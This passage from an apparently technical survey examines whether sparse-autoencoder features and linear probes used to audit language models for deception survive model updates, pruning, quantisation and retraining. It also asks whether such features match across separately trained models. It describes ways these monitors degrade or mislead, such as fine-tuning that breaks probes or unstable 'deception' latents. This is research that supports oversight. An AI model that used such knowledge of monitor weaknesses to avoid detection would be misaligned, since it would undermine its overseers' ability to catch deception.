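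Other studies reduce retraining noise by reusing the old SAE. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on text written by the previous generation. They also trained a matched control on the same amount of real text, to separate the effect of synthetic text from that of more training. At each generation, they tested the original SAE unchanged and also fine-tuned a copy of it, starting from the original weights each time.

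The unchanged SAE did worse on the models trained on synthetic text than on the controls, and the gap grew. Fine-tuning the SAE largely restored reconstruction. On Pythia, classifiers that used every latent also recovered, but those that used only one, two or five remained worse because the information had spread over more latents. On Gemma, the effect varied between layers and measures.

A likely reason is basis ambiguity, which can also lead SAEs trained with different seeds to learn different features. So even if an auditor fine-tunes an old SAE and its reconstruction error returns to normal, its "deception" latent may have become less useful.

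The studies differ in how much retraining noise they allow:

| Design | Studies | Retraining noise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE, unchanged | Kissane, Galichin, Gupte and their colleagues | None | May miss features new to the later version |
| Old SAE, fine-tuned from its existing weights | Kissane, Gupte and their colleagues | Reduced by the shared start | Latents can look preserved because they barely trained |
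| One dictionary for all versions | Du, Minder and their colleagues | None between versions | The dictionary still depends on its seed |
| New SAE for each version | Stecher and colleagues | Full | A missing latent may be the SAE's fault |

During fine-tuning, a latent that never fires on the new model version receives little or no training, so it keeps its old direction and appears stable. An auditor should check that a latent still fires before concluding that it survived.

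If the new version needs its own SAE, training a second SAE on the old version with a different seed gives a baseline. Suppose 75% of latents have a match when only the seed changes, and 60% when the model changes too. The seed alone can account for 25 of the 40 percentage points of unmatched latents, so only about 15 are evidence of a change in the model.

### Pruning and quantisation

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Pruning does this by setting some of its weights to zero. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models, and with copies of the original SAEs that they had pruned as well. These are the explained variances at layer 12 of Gemma:

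| Activations | Original SAE | Original SAE with 25% of weights pruned | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.859 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.750 |
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.883 |

A new SAE brought little improvement in the residual stream, which most of the SAEs discussed so far decompose. The improvement was larger for the MLP output, but that row should be read with some caution. The model's loss without any SAE was 5.06 in the original SAE's test and 3.13 in the other two, so the tests may not have used the same model or text.

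SAEs with better reconstruction didn't always have more useful latents. One test edits latents to change a single fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving the city's other facts unchanged. On the MLP output, the original SAE scored 0.55, its pruned copy 0.47 and the new SAE only 0.19. Results for the residual stream were mixed. None of these tests matched individual latents, so they don't show how many latents kept their labels.

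The 2025 study left quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, to future work. For quantisation, the best evidence comes from linear probes.

### Do linear probes last longer?

A linear probe needs no dictionary, so its failure after an update can't be due to a retrained SAE. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

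| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| Quantisation of weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| Quantisation adjusted to activations | −0.006 | 0.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −0.057 | 54% |

LoRA trains a small add-on to the weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantised model. Quantisation alone did almost no harm to existing probes, but fine-tuning often made them much worse. Retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present but represented differently. Duan also tried realigning the new activations with the old ones, without new labels, and this repaired all 111 failures tested.

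Tsatsos found that probes lost almost no performance after much heavier training of the models. The study trained probes to detect harmful requests on four pretrained models, then applied them to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

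The two results are easier to reconcile when compared on the same task. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. Duan also used XSTest, for a probe that detects requests a model should refuse. Only 8% of that probe's tests showed a large loss, compared with 57% for private information. How well a probe keeps working after a model update therefore seems to depend heavily on what it detects.

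The angle of rotation did not reliably predict whether a probe would fail. A probe measures the activation along only one direction, so changes in other directions don't affect it. In Tsatsos's reasoning models, directions unrelated to safety had rotated about as much as the safety directions. An SAE latent could likewise fail a cosine similarity test between model versions and still fire on the right text.

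An old alarm threshold can stop working even if AUC is stable. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. On a second set of prompts, which sounded harmful but were not, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% on the pretrained models and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make probes less dependent on exact directions by describing each activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of reference inputs. In a test modelled on Duan's, a version that doesn't require choosing a layer held up better than standard probes under both quantisation and fine-tuning.

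### A new release trained from scratch

If a developer trains the next release from new random weights, there is no reason to expect the old directions to line up with the new ones, even if both models represent the same things. The developer can't simply apply the old SAE to the new activations, which may not even have the same number of dimensions. The available studies compare models of different sizes or from different developers, not successive releases of one model, so their evidence is indirect.

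One approach is to translate features from one model to another. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a map between two models' residual streams, using a matrix multiplication and a constant offset. They used it to transfer SAE weights from a small model to a larger one. Starting from these weights reduced the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE by up to 50%, which suggests that much of the old dictionary was still useful. But the new SAE still needed training, so an auditor would have to check its feature labels again.

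Probes may also transfer in only one direction. In the tests with reference inputs, a probe trained on a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. A probe trained on the larger model performed near chance on the smaller one.

Another approach keeps the list of latents and learns new directions for each model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four small models from different developers. It explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. They could add another model by training only a new encoder and decoder for it, and reuse the existing explanations.

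This would save an auditor much of the labelling work for a new release. However, training pushes the new model's encoder to select the same latents as the original models on the same text, so some of the agreement is a result of the training. The set of latents is also fixed before the new model is added, so it has no latent for a kind of deception that only the new release has learned.

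## Do separately trained models learn the same features?

An auditor who has labelled one model's latents would save a lot of work if another developer's model had the same features. The universality hypothesis predicts that separately trained models learn the same features, but it has a strong and a weak form.

The strong form of the claim is that separately trained models learn the same individual features. A second model would then have its own "deception" feature that fires on the same text, and researchers could reuse the label. The weak form is that models arrange what they represent in similar ways, though their individual features may differ. For example, both might place lying close to fraud and far from cooking. Researchers might then be able to translate one model's activations into another's, but they would have to recheck each label afterwards.

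The idea that separately trained models learn similar features is older than SAEs. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues paired neurons from separately trained image networks. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues proposed universality as one of their main claims, meaning that similar features, connected by similar circuits, form across models and tasks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues extended the idea to SAEs by comparing latents from two one-layer language models.

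### Pairing latents by when they fire

Because directions in separately trained models need not line up, researchers pair latents that fire on the same text instead of comparing cosines. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in three steps:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text. For each latent in one SAE, find the latent in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly.
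2. Discard latents that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top tokens in common, and cases where several latents have the same partner.
3. Compare how the remaining latents' decoder directions are arranged in the two dictionaries.

They used two measures for the last step. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) transforms the two sets of directions to line them up as well as possible, then averages the resulting correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis), which is stricter, measures the distance between every pair of latents in one dictionary and checks whether the corresponding latents in the other are similarly close together or far apart.

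For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairing gave less than 0.001. The two models' latents therefore had a similar broad arrangement, but the distances between latents agreed only weakly.

Latents for related concepts were often arranged similarly across models too. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 pairs of latents for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. The result was weaker for 21 pairs of country latents in two Gemma models, which had an SVCCA of 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling. About 7% of shuffles scored at least 0.39.

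These results support the weak form only for some of the latents. The filters typically kept about 20% of pairs, so the scores describe the latents that matched best. The text sample was also small. A "deception" latent that fires five times per million tokens would probably not fire at all in 30,000 tokens.

Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) also matched latents by their activity to compare a Transformer with Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. Ognev and colleagues describe the matches in both studies as only partial.

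### When a failed match is the SAE's fault

If a latent in one model's SAE has no match in the other's, the models may still share the feature, because the second SAE may have missed it, as with model updates. Even on a single Pythia model, 58% of the latents in one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had no match in another SAE trained from a different seed.

The share of pairs that Lan and colleagues kept depended heavily on the SAEs. They usually kept 20 to 30% with public SAEs, some trained on about 8 billion tokens, but only 2 to 4% with their own Pythia SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens. They also kept only 7% of pairs between Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, although the models are closely related. Of the SAEs for these two models, one had twice as many latents as the other and a different activation function, which may explain much of the mismatch.

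Running the same comparison on two SAEs trained on one model can show how much they differ even when the model is the same. Lan and colleagues did this for Pythia-70m, where SAEs from different seeds had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at matching layers. For a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the figure was 0.94. The score of 0.70 for two different Gemma models falls between these baselines, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.70 and a perfect score of 1 comes from differences between the models. A useful baseline would need SAEs of the same quality trained on the same Gemma models.

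Ognev and colleagues came closer to this. They trained separate TopK SAEs on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they compared activations only at points where all four had just read the same stretch of text. They then matched each latent with the one whose activity correlated with it most, and did the same for two Qwen3 SAEs with different seeds:

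| What they paired | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Single entries of the activations, different models | 0.14 |
| Latents of separate SAEs, different models | 0.45 |
| Latents of separate SAEs, same model but different seeds | 0.77 |

If the four models represented exactly the same things, the score might be near 0.77 instead of 0.45. Changing only the seed lowers the correlation by 0.23 from a perfect score, and changing the model as well lowers it by 0.55, so SAE noise could very roughly account for two-fifths of the disagreement. The rest could reflect real differences between the models or come from comparing layers that do different jobs. The baseline also comes from only one pair of seeds on one model.

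### Agreement in a shared dictionary

Like a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several models removes the need to match features between them. But training it this way may create the agreement that researchers hope to find.

Three designs do this in different ways. In Universal SAEs, developed for vision models by Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), one randomly chosen model encodes each batch of data, and every model's decoder must reconstruct that model's activations from the result. SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues (2026), adds up the latent values from all the models and keeps the largest totals. SharedSAE, by Ognev and colleagues, is similar, but it gives each model equal weight and selects the latents using a single model half of the time.

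One way to detect imposed agreement is to let each model choose its latents alone after training. Ognev and colleagues trained all three designs on their four language models, using their own reimplementation of Universal SAEs, and measured how strongly each latent's values correlated between models:

| Design | Models choose latents together | Each model chooses alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
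| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | No such mode | 0.00 |

SPARC looked best until each model had to select its latents separately. Its median of zero comes mostly from rarely used latents. On a typical token, all four models still had 49 of their 128 selected latents in common, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. But their selections differed for most of the dictionary, so a label written for one model could not be relied on in another.

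SharedSAE's 0.79 is slightly above the 0.77 for two separate SAEs on the same model, but its training directly encourages this agreement by making each model's latent values help rebuild the other models' activations. When Ognev and colleagues removed that part of the loss in an earlier, shorter experiment, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of shared examples among a latent's 50 strongest fell from 20 to 10. Each model's own reconstruction hardly changed. The models still had to share a choice of latents during training, so the 0.70 doesn't measure natural agreement either.

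A better argument for common structure is that SharedSAE explained nearly as much of the variance as separate SAEs did, even though it used the same 32,768 latents for four models instead of one. If the models had little in common, the gap should have been much larger.

The researchers also tested properties that the training did not directly reward. They wrote one description for each of 90 selected latents without knowing which model the examples came from, and 88 of the descriptions fitted all four models. The models agreed less on how strongly each latent influenced the output, with an average correlation of 0.48 between models. A shared "deception" latent could therefore fire on the same text in two models but have different effects when an auditor strengthened or removed it.

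Ognev and colleagues also looked for latents that belonged to only one model. After checking the apparent cases, they found 24 that responded in a single model, or 0.07% of the dictionary. But the training favours latents that are useful to several models, so features specific to one model could be much more common than this.

### Do whole representations converge?

Ognev and colleagues tested the weak form without SAEs by fitting a linear map from one model's raw activations to another's. The map explained 61% of the variance on average. Much of what one model represents can therefore be predicted from the other, even though separate SAEs divide it up differently.

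In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader version of the weak form, the platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from text or images. Researchers test this by giving images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then checking whether both models treat the same items as similar. Even perfect agreement would not establish the strong form, because SAEs can divide the same space into different latents.

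Some of the early evidence came from similarity scores that are higher for larger models even when the models share nothing. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first affects measures such as CKA (centered kernel alignment), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. Its score for two unrelated sets of activations rises with the ratio of dimensions to items. The second is that researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, and so more chances of a high score.

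Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, then recalculate the best score over all pairs of layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

s_corrected = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. A different measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, still had a correlation of about 0.85 with ability after the correction. They concluded that models converge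 on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this contrast mixes up two differences between the measures. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the items and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two differences, they connected all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counted the links that both trees contained. By this measure, similarity between models also remained after correcting for chance, and it generally rose with model size.

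You and colleagues take this as evidence of agreement on a larger scale. But such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so some agreement with the local measure is guaranteed. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

They also tested distances by giving a shared link less weight if its length differed between the models. When a 10% difference reduced a link's weight to 39%, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. As they required closer agreement, the advantage of larger models faded. In these studies, then, exact distances converge much less than the relations between items do.

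The surviving agreement may also be coarse, because in a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may be loosely related to it. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the share of the ten nearest neighbours common to an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a captioned picture of a car, for instance, the image model's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make. The models did share broad categories, since agreement stayed stable as the collection grew when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items.

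This is less discouraging for an auditor comparing two language models, because Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew.

### What shared inputs and training data explain

Models can also look alike because they receive the same input. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. The architectures and problems were the same, so chance inflation from the number of dimensions can't easily explain this difference. Similar architectures seem to produce similar representations before training, and training makes them less alike.

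Lan and colleagues' control doesn't rule out the possibility that SAE latents are similar across models because the models receive the same input. They compared SAEs for a trained Pythia model with SAEs for a randomised one and found little similarity. Comparing two different randomised models would be more relevant, since the activations of both would still contain information about the input words. Training a shared dictionary on two randomised models would likewise show how much of its agreement comes from the input.

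Usama and Chang also found that similarity depended on the stage of processing. They divided each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They concluded that the models read problems in similar ways but reason about them differently. The size of this drop is uncertain, because they also reported an average of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

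Other results also suggest that features that describe the text may be more universal than those that determine what the model does next. Lan and colleagues found that features were most similar in middle layers and less similar in later ones, and Ognev and colleagues found that features' labels carried over between models better than their effects on the output. An auditor would have more reason to expect two models to share a feature for recognising passages about lying than one they use when they lie.

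Shared training data probably explains much of the agreement too. Usama and Chang cite Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025), who identify overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similar representations. Most of the pairs that Lan and colleagues studied came from the same model family. Ognev and colleagues used models from four developers, but all four were trained on large collections of general text. Their measures of agreement barely changed when they tested the shared dictionary on Wikipedia instead of the web text used to train it. This shows that the agreement doesn't depend on the dictionary's training text, but the base models may all have been trained on Wikipedia.

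Agreement between models trained on shared text can't show whether a feature reflects something about the world or only a pattern in that text. Comparing models trained on deliberately different data would help to distinguish these possibilities. Shared text may be reason enough for an auditor to expect a common feature for stories about deception, but it is a weaker reason to expect one for deceptive behaviour that a model learned during its developer's own later training.

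## Can training be changed so that dictionaries agree?

Comparing two models would be easier if SAEs trained on the same model agreed more closely. Researchers have tried to increase agreement by restricting the directions an SAE can learn, changing its loss or encoder, and combining several runs. Most of these methods make dictionaries more alike, but that helps an auditor only if the dictionaries also get closer to what the model represents.

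### Building directions from the data

An ordinary SAE can point its decoder directions anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each direction from real activations instead. They group the activations into 32,000 clusters, keep the cluster centres, and define the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is a decoder direction, and each row of C is a cluster centre. The weights in each row of W are never negative and add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of centres. Λ is a small correction that lets a direction lie slightly outside the range of possible averages. Training changes W and Λ but not C.

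On the vision model DINOv2, matched latents from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3% and 89.5%.

This comparison has the flaw described earlier: every archetypal run started from the same cluster centres. To find out how much the constraint itself contributes, Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same start:

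| SAE | Starting directions | DINOv2: average cosine | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: average cosine | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| TopK | Cluster centres | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The ordinary SAEs that started from the centres agreed better than the archetypal ones and explained more variance. In another test, Brzozowski and Chung started archetypal SAEs for Pythia from random weights. After 50 million tokens, the average best-match cosine between runs was about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The constraint slowed convergence in these tests, but they cover only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not vary the training settings.

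Archetypal SAEs did better in two tests where Fel and colleagues compared them with known answers. In the first, they made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and checked whether any single latent indicated when a given object was present. Archetypal SAEs were right 94 to 96% of the time, compared with 81 to 83% for TopK SAEs. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set. In the second test, archetypal dictionaries came closer to the directions that image classifiers use for their classes.

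The cluster centres alone can't explain the collage result, since clustering without an SAE scored only 76 to 77%. But an ordinary SAE that started from the centres might have done as well as the archetypal one.

### Putting the latents in order

Wang and colleagues extend the Matryoshka SAE by making every latent its own level. The loss is

L = Σ p(ℓ) ‖x − x̂_ℓ‖²

where x̂_ℓ is the reconstruction from the first ℓ latents and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that reconstruction. Because early latents count towards more of these reconstructions, training should put the most useful ones first. Two runs should then learn the same latents in the same order.

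Wang and colleagues offer a proof that this loss is lowest for the true dictionary, with its features in order of frequency, if the dictionary meets the spark condition. The proof relies on the claim that the best solution for all the levels together is also best for the full dictionary. This claim fails when directions overlap. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features, each with strength 1, whose directions have a cosine of 0.3, and the loss weights both levels equally. With the correct values, the first level has an error of 1 and the second has none. If the first latent's value rises to 1.15, the errors become 0.93 and 0.02, so the wrong value gives a lower total. Feature hedging in Matryoshka SAEs arises in a similar way.

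The method can still work in practice. On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true dictionary, compared with 0.48 for ordinary SAEs. Agreement between runs was also higher, at 0.66 compared with 0.57. On artificial data modelled on Song and colleagues' experiments, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as other types, though the order of their features was more reproducible.

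On Gemma-2-2B, roughly the first thousand latents agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the full dictionaries agreed less, and reconstruction was slightly worse. If a "deception" feature is rare, its latent would probably come late in the order, where the method doesn't help.

### Changing the encoder

Nelson and colleagues changed TopK SAEs in three steps. They allowed negative latent values, penalised overlap between the directions of latents likely to fire together, and replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. They call the versions with the penalty identifiable SAEs.

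| SAE | Artificial data: average cosine | Pythia-160M: average cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap in firing | Pythia-160M: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

Overlap in firing compares which matched latents are active in two SAEs on the same input. It is 1 if the SAEs always use the same ones.

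The complete method was almost perfectly reproducible on the artificial data but less reproducible than the ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia. The artificial features could have negative strengths, which an ordinary TopK latent can't represent, so allowing negative values was bound to help on that data. On Pythia, the most accurate SAE was the least reproducible. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, because the five-step encoder can reconstruct accurately. All four types did about equally well at identifying known concepts.

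Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a simpler change. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder row can drift until it is almost perpendicular to its decoder direction, and such latents tend not to recur in other SAEs. Aligned training fixes the product of the two for every latent:

wᵢ · dᵢ = 1

Here wᵢ is the encoder row and dᵢ is the decoder direction. If the activation is exactly dᵢ and the offsets are zero, the latent takes the value 1 and rebuilds the activation perfectly.

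On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, aligned SAEs agreed better across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training, whether or not they started from the same initialization. Reconstruction generally improved, and the share of dead latents fell to almost zero, from about 20% in small ReLU SAEs. Dead latents usually match poorly, so having fewer of them may explain some of the better agreement. The comparison between seeds used only decoder directions, so it doesn't show whether matched latents fire on the same text.

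### Finding the best values for each input

If an SAE's encoder picks the wrong latents for an input, training updates the wrong decoder directions. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder and solve a separate problem for each activation x:

minimise ½‖x − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ Σ aⱼ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0

The vector a contains the latents' values. Their method, ConSDL, repeats three steps:

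1. Improve a in many small steps until it gives a good reconstruction with few active latents.
2. Adjust the values of those latents without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small.
3. Hold the values fixed and update the dictionary, penalising pairs of latents that fire together and point in similar directions.

Choi and colleagues tested this on 16 versions of artificial activations with 768 dimensions and 3,072 to 12,288 features, about 60 of them active at a time. In some versions all features were equally common, and in others their frequencies were very unequal. ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16. With equally common features, TopK SAEs had a similarity to the true dictionary of 0.98 with 3,072 features but only 0.18 with 12,288, which is barely better than chance.

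On real activations from four small models, the gain was smaller. ConSDL's average cosine between matched latents was 0.84, which is 18% above the average of six other SAE types but only 2% above the best of them. Its lead over the best alternative was larger, at 13%, when measured by how closely the values of matched latents agreed across inputs. Reconstruction was similar, and the latents were usually about as good for classifying images and text. On DINOv2, though, classification with five latents scored 0.50, against 0.54 for the best alternative. ConSDL is also slower to train because it solves a problem for every input, and Choi and colleagues did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

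Better agreement between seeds did not improve agreement between dictionary sizes. In one example from the image model CLIP, a ConSDL latent for golden retrievers corresponded, in a dictionary four times larger, to six latents for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. A ReLU SAE had almost the same latent at both sizes, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights to narrow the choice among dictionaries that reconstruct activations about equally well.

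They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds. The penalty raised the share of latents still in use that had a match from fewer than 2% to about 35%, under the strict rule that tests both encoder and decoder. But it also caused about 90% of latents to collapse. In the SAEs with 40 active latents per token, 16,384 latents remained in use without the penalty and only 1,699 with it. The number of matching latents therefore rose by a much smaller factor than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

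Smaller dictionaries often agree better anyway. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents to check.

They also tested the latents by steering. An attempt succeeded if a language model judged that the text had moved towards the concept in the latent's explanation. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, but the second figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents because they had no valid explanation. If those count as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8%, not much better than without it.

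### Training SAEs together

Instead of hoping that separate runs will agree, researchers can reward agreement directly. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs at once and add this term to the loss:

α (1 − average best-match cosine)

The average covers every pair of SAEs, and α sets the strength of the term. They also restart an SAE with new random weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training. They call the combination mutual feature regularisation.

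The method recovered more of the true features on artificial data. Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs together on GPT-2 small, each with a different number of active latents. Reconstruction error fell from 0.00160 to 0.00132 in the sparsest SAE but rose from 0.00105 to 0.00114 in the least sparse. These SAEs were poor by normal standards. They were trained on only 2 million tokens, and replacing the first MLP layer's output with their reconstructions raised GPT-2's loss from 3.12 to about 10.

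The loss rewards agreement within such a group, so this agreement is not independent evidence that a feature is real. A fairer test would train two groups separately and compare one SAE from each.

### Combining separate runs

Another approach is to accept that runs differ and keep the latents from all of them. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, average the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different seeds. They prove that this is equivalent to joining the dictionaries into one and dividing each latent's value by the number of SAEs.

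How much combining runs improves agreement depends on how often a latent reappears. If a latent appears in half of all runs, eight runs have a 99.6% chance of including it. If it appears in only 5% of runs, the chance is 34%. Combining runs is therefore most useful for features that recur some of the time. The drawback is that a latent that appears in every run will appear eight times in the combined dictionary.

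To reduce this redundancy, Gadgil and colleagues also trained SAEs in sequence, each reconstructing the error left by those before it. They compared both methods with a single SAE with as many latents as the combined dictionary. Across three language models, combining SAEs could improve reconstruction, stability and performance on tasks such as detecting concepts.

Gerasimov and colleagues combine runs without making the dictionary larger. They pool the latents from several GPT-2 SAEs, remove near-duplicates, and estimate how often each remaining latent recurs. They then start a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible latents and train it briefly. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, and its scores on SAEBench were competitive. SAEs built from the least reproducible latents did much worse.

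This result shows that a reproducible dictionary can also be accurate, although building one takes several training runs. During the final training, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. The method also discards the latents that recur least. If the only latent for a rare kind of deception is among them, an auditor would do better with the full pool.

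### When is agreement evidence?

A match between two runs is evidence that a latent represents a real feature only if the runs could have disagreed. Suppose that latents for real features recur in 90% of runs and accidental latents in 10%. Finding a latent again in an independent run then multiplies the odds that it is real by nine. If both runs use the same seed and data order, every latent recurs, real or not, so the odds don't change. Starting every run from the same cluster centres also weakens the evidence, but to a lesser degree.

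Duplicate latents can also inflate agreement. When Choi and colleagues left out the penalty on similar latents, ConSDL's average cosine between runs on CLIP was 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates. With the penalty, the average cosine was 0.78 and only one latent was a duplicate.

Tests on artificial data give some support for using agreement between runs as a guide to accuracy. Across the methods and datasets that Choi and colleagues tested, agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with similarity to the true dictionary. A method whose runs agree more is therefore usually more accurate, at least when the data are sums of a few fixed directions.

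The link is weaker for individual latents. When Marks and colleagues compared two ordinary SAEs, a latent's similarity to its match in the other SAE had a correlation of 0.63 with its similarity to a true feature. Each SAE could contain about 15 latents that closely matched latents in the other but resembled no true feature. Most of them rarely fired. In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, ordinary SAEs were more similar to one another (0.57) than to the true dictionary (0.48), so the runs probably made some of the same mistakes.

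The methods differ in what else their developers tested besides the similarity of decoder directions:

| Method | Test against known features | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAEs | Image classes and objects in collages | Reconstruction |
| Ordered SAEs | Artificial data | Order of latents, reconstruction |
| Identifiable SAEs | Artificial data | Which latents fire, SAEBench |
| Aligned training | None | Reconstruction on a separate text collection, SAEBench |
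| Weight penalty | None | Steering, SAEBench |
| Mutual feature regularisation | Artificial data | Reconstruction, effect on the model's loss |
| Combined SAEs | None | Reconstruction of held-out activations, concept detection |
| Pool of recurring latents | None | Reconstruction of held-out activations, SAEBench |
| ConSDL | Artificial data | Latents' values on held-out inputs, classification |

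ConSDL has the strongest support because it recovered known features under the widest range of conditions, and its latents' values also agreed on new inputs. Its results on real models are much worse than those on artificial data, perhaps because real activations are not simple sums of fixed directions.

Steering is the most direct test in this table of a latent's effect on the model, but it checks one latent at a time. The removal test that Li applied to ordinary ReLU SAEs would show whether matched latents have the same effect. If a training method raised the share of matched pairs that pass this test, an auditor would have a better reason to trust a matched "deception" latent than a higher cosine similarity provides.

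## What can an auditor conclude from a feature?

An auditor who has found a "deception" latent still has to decide what to write in the audit report. Four claims are tempting:

- This feature is present and influences the output.
- No feature for X exists.
- This feature will fire whenever the model does X.
- The last version's audit still holds.

SAE instability does little to weaken a well-tested claim that a feature influences the output, but it is a serious problem for the other three claims.

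### "This feature is present and influences the output"

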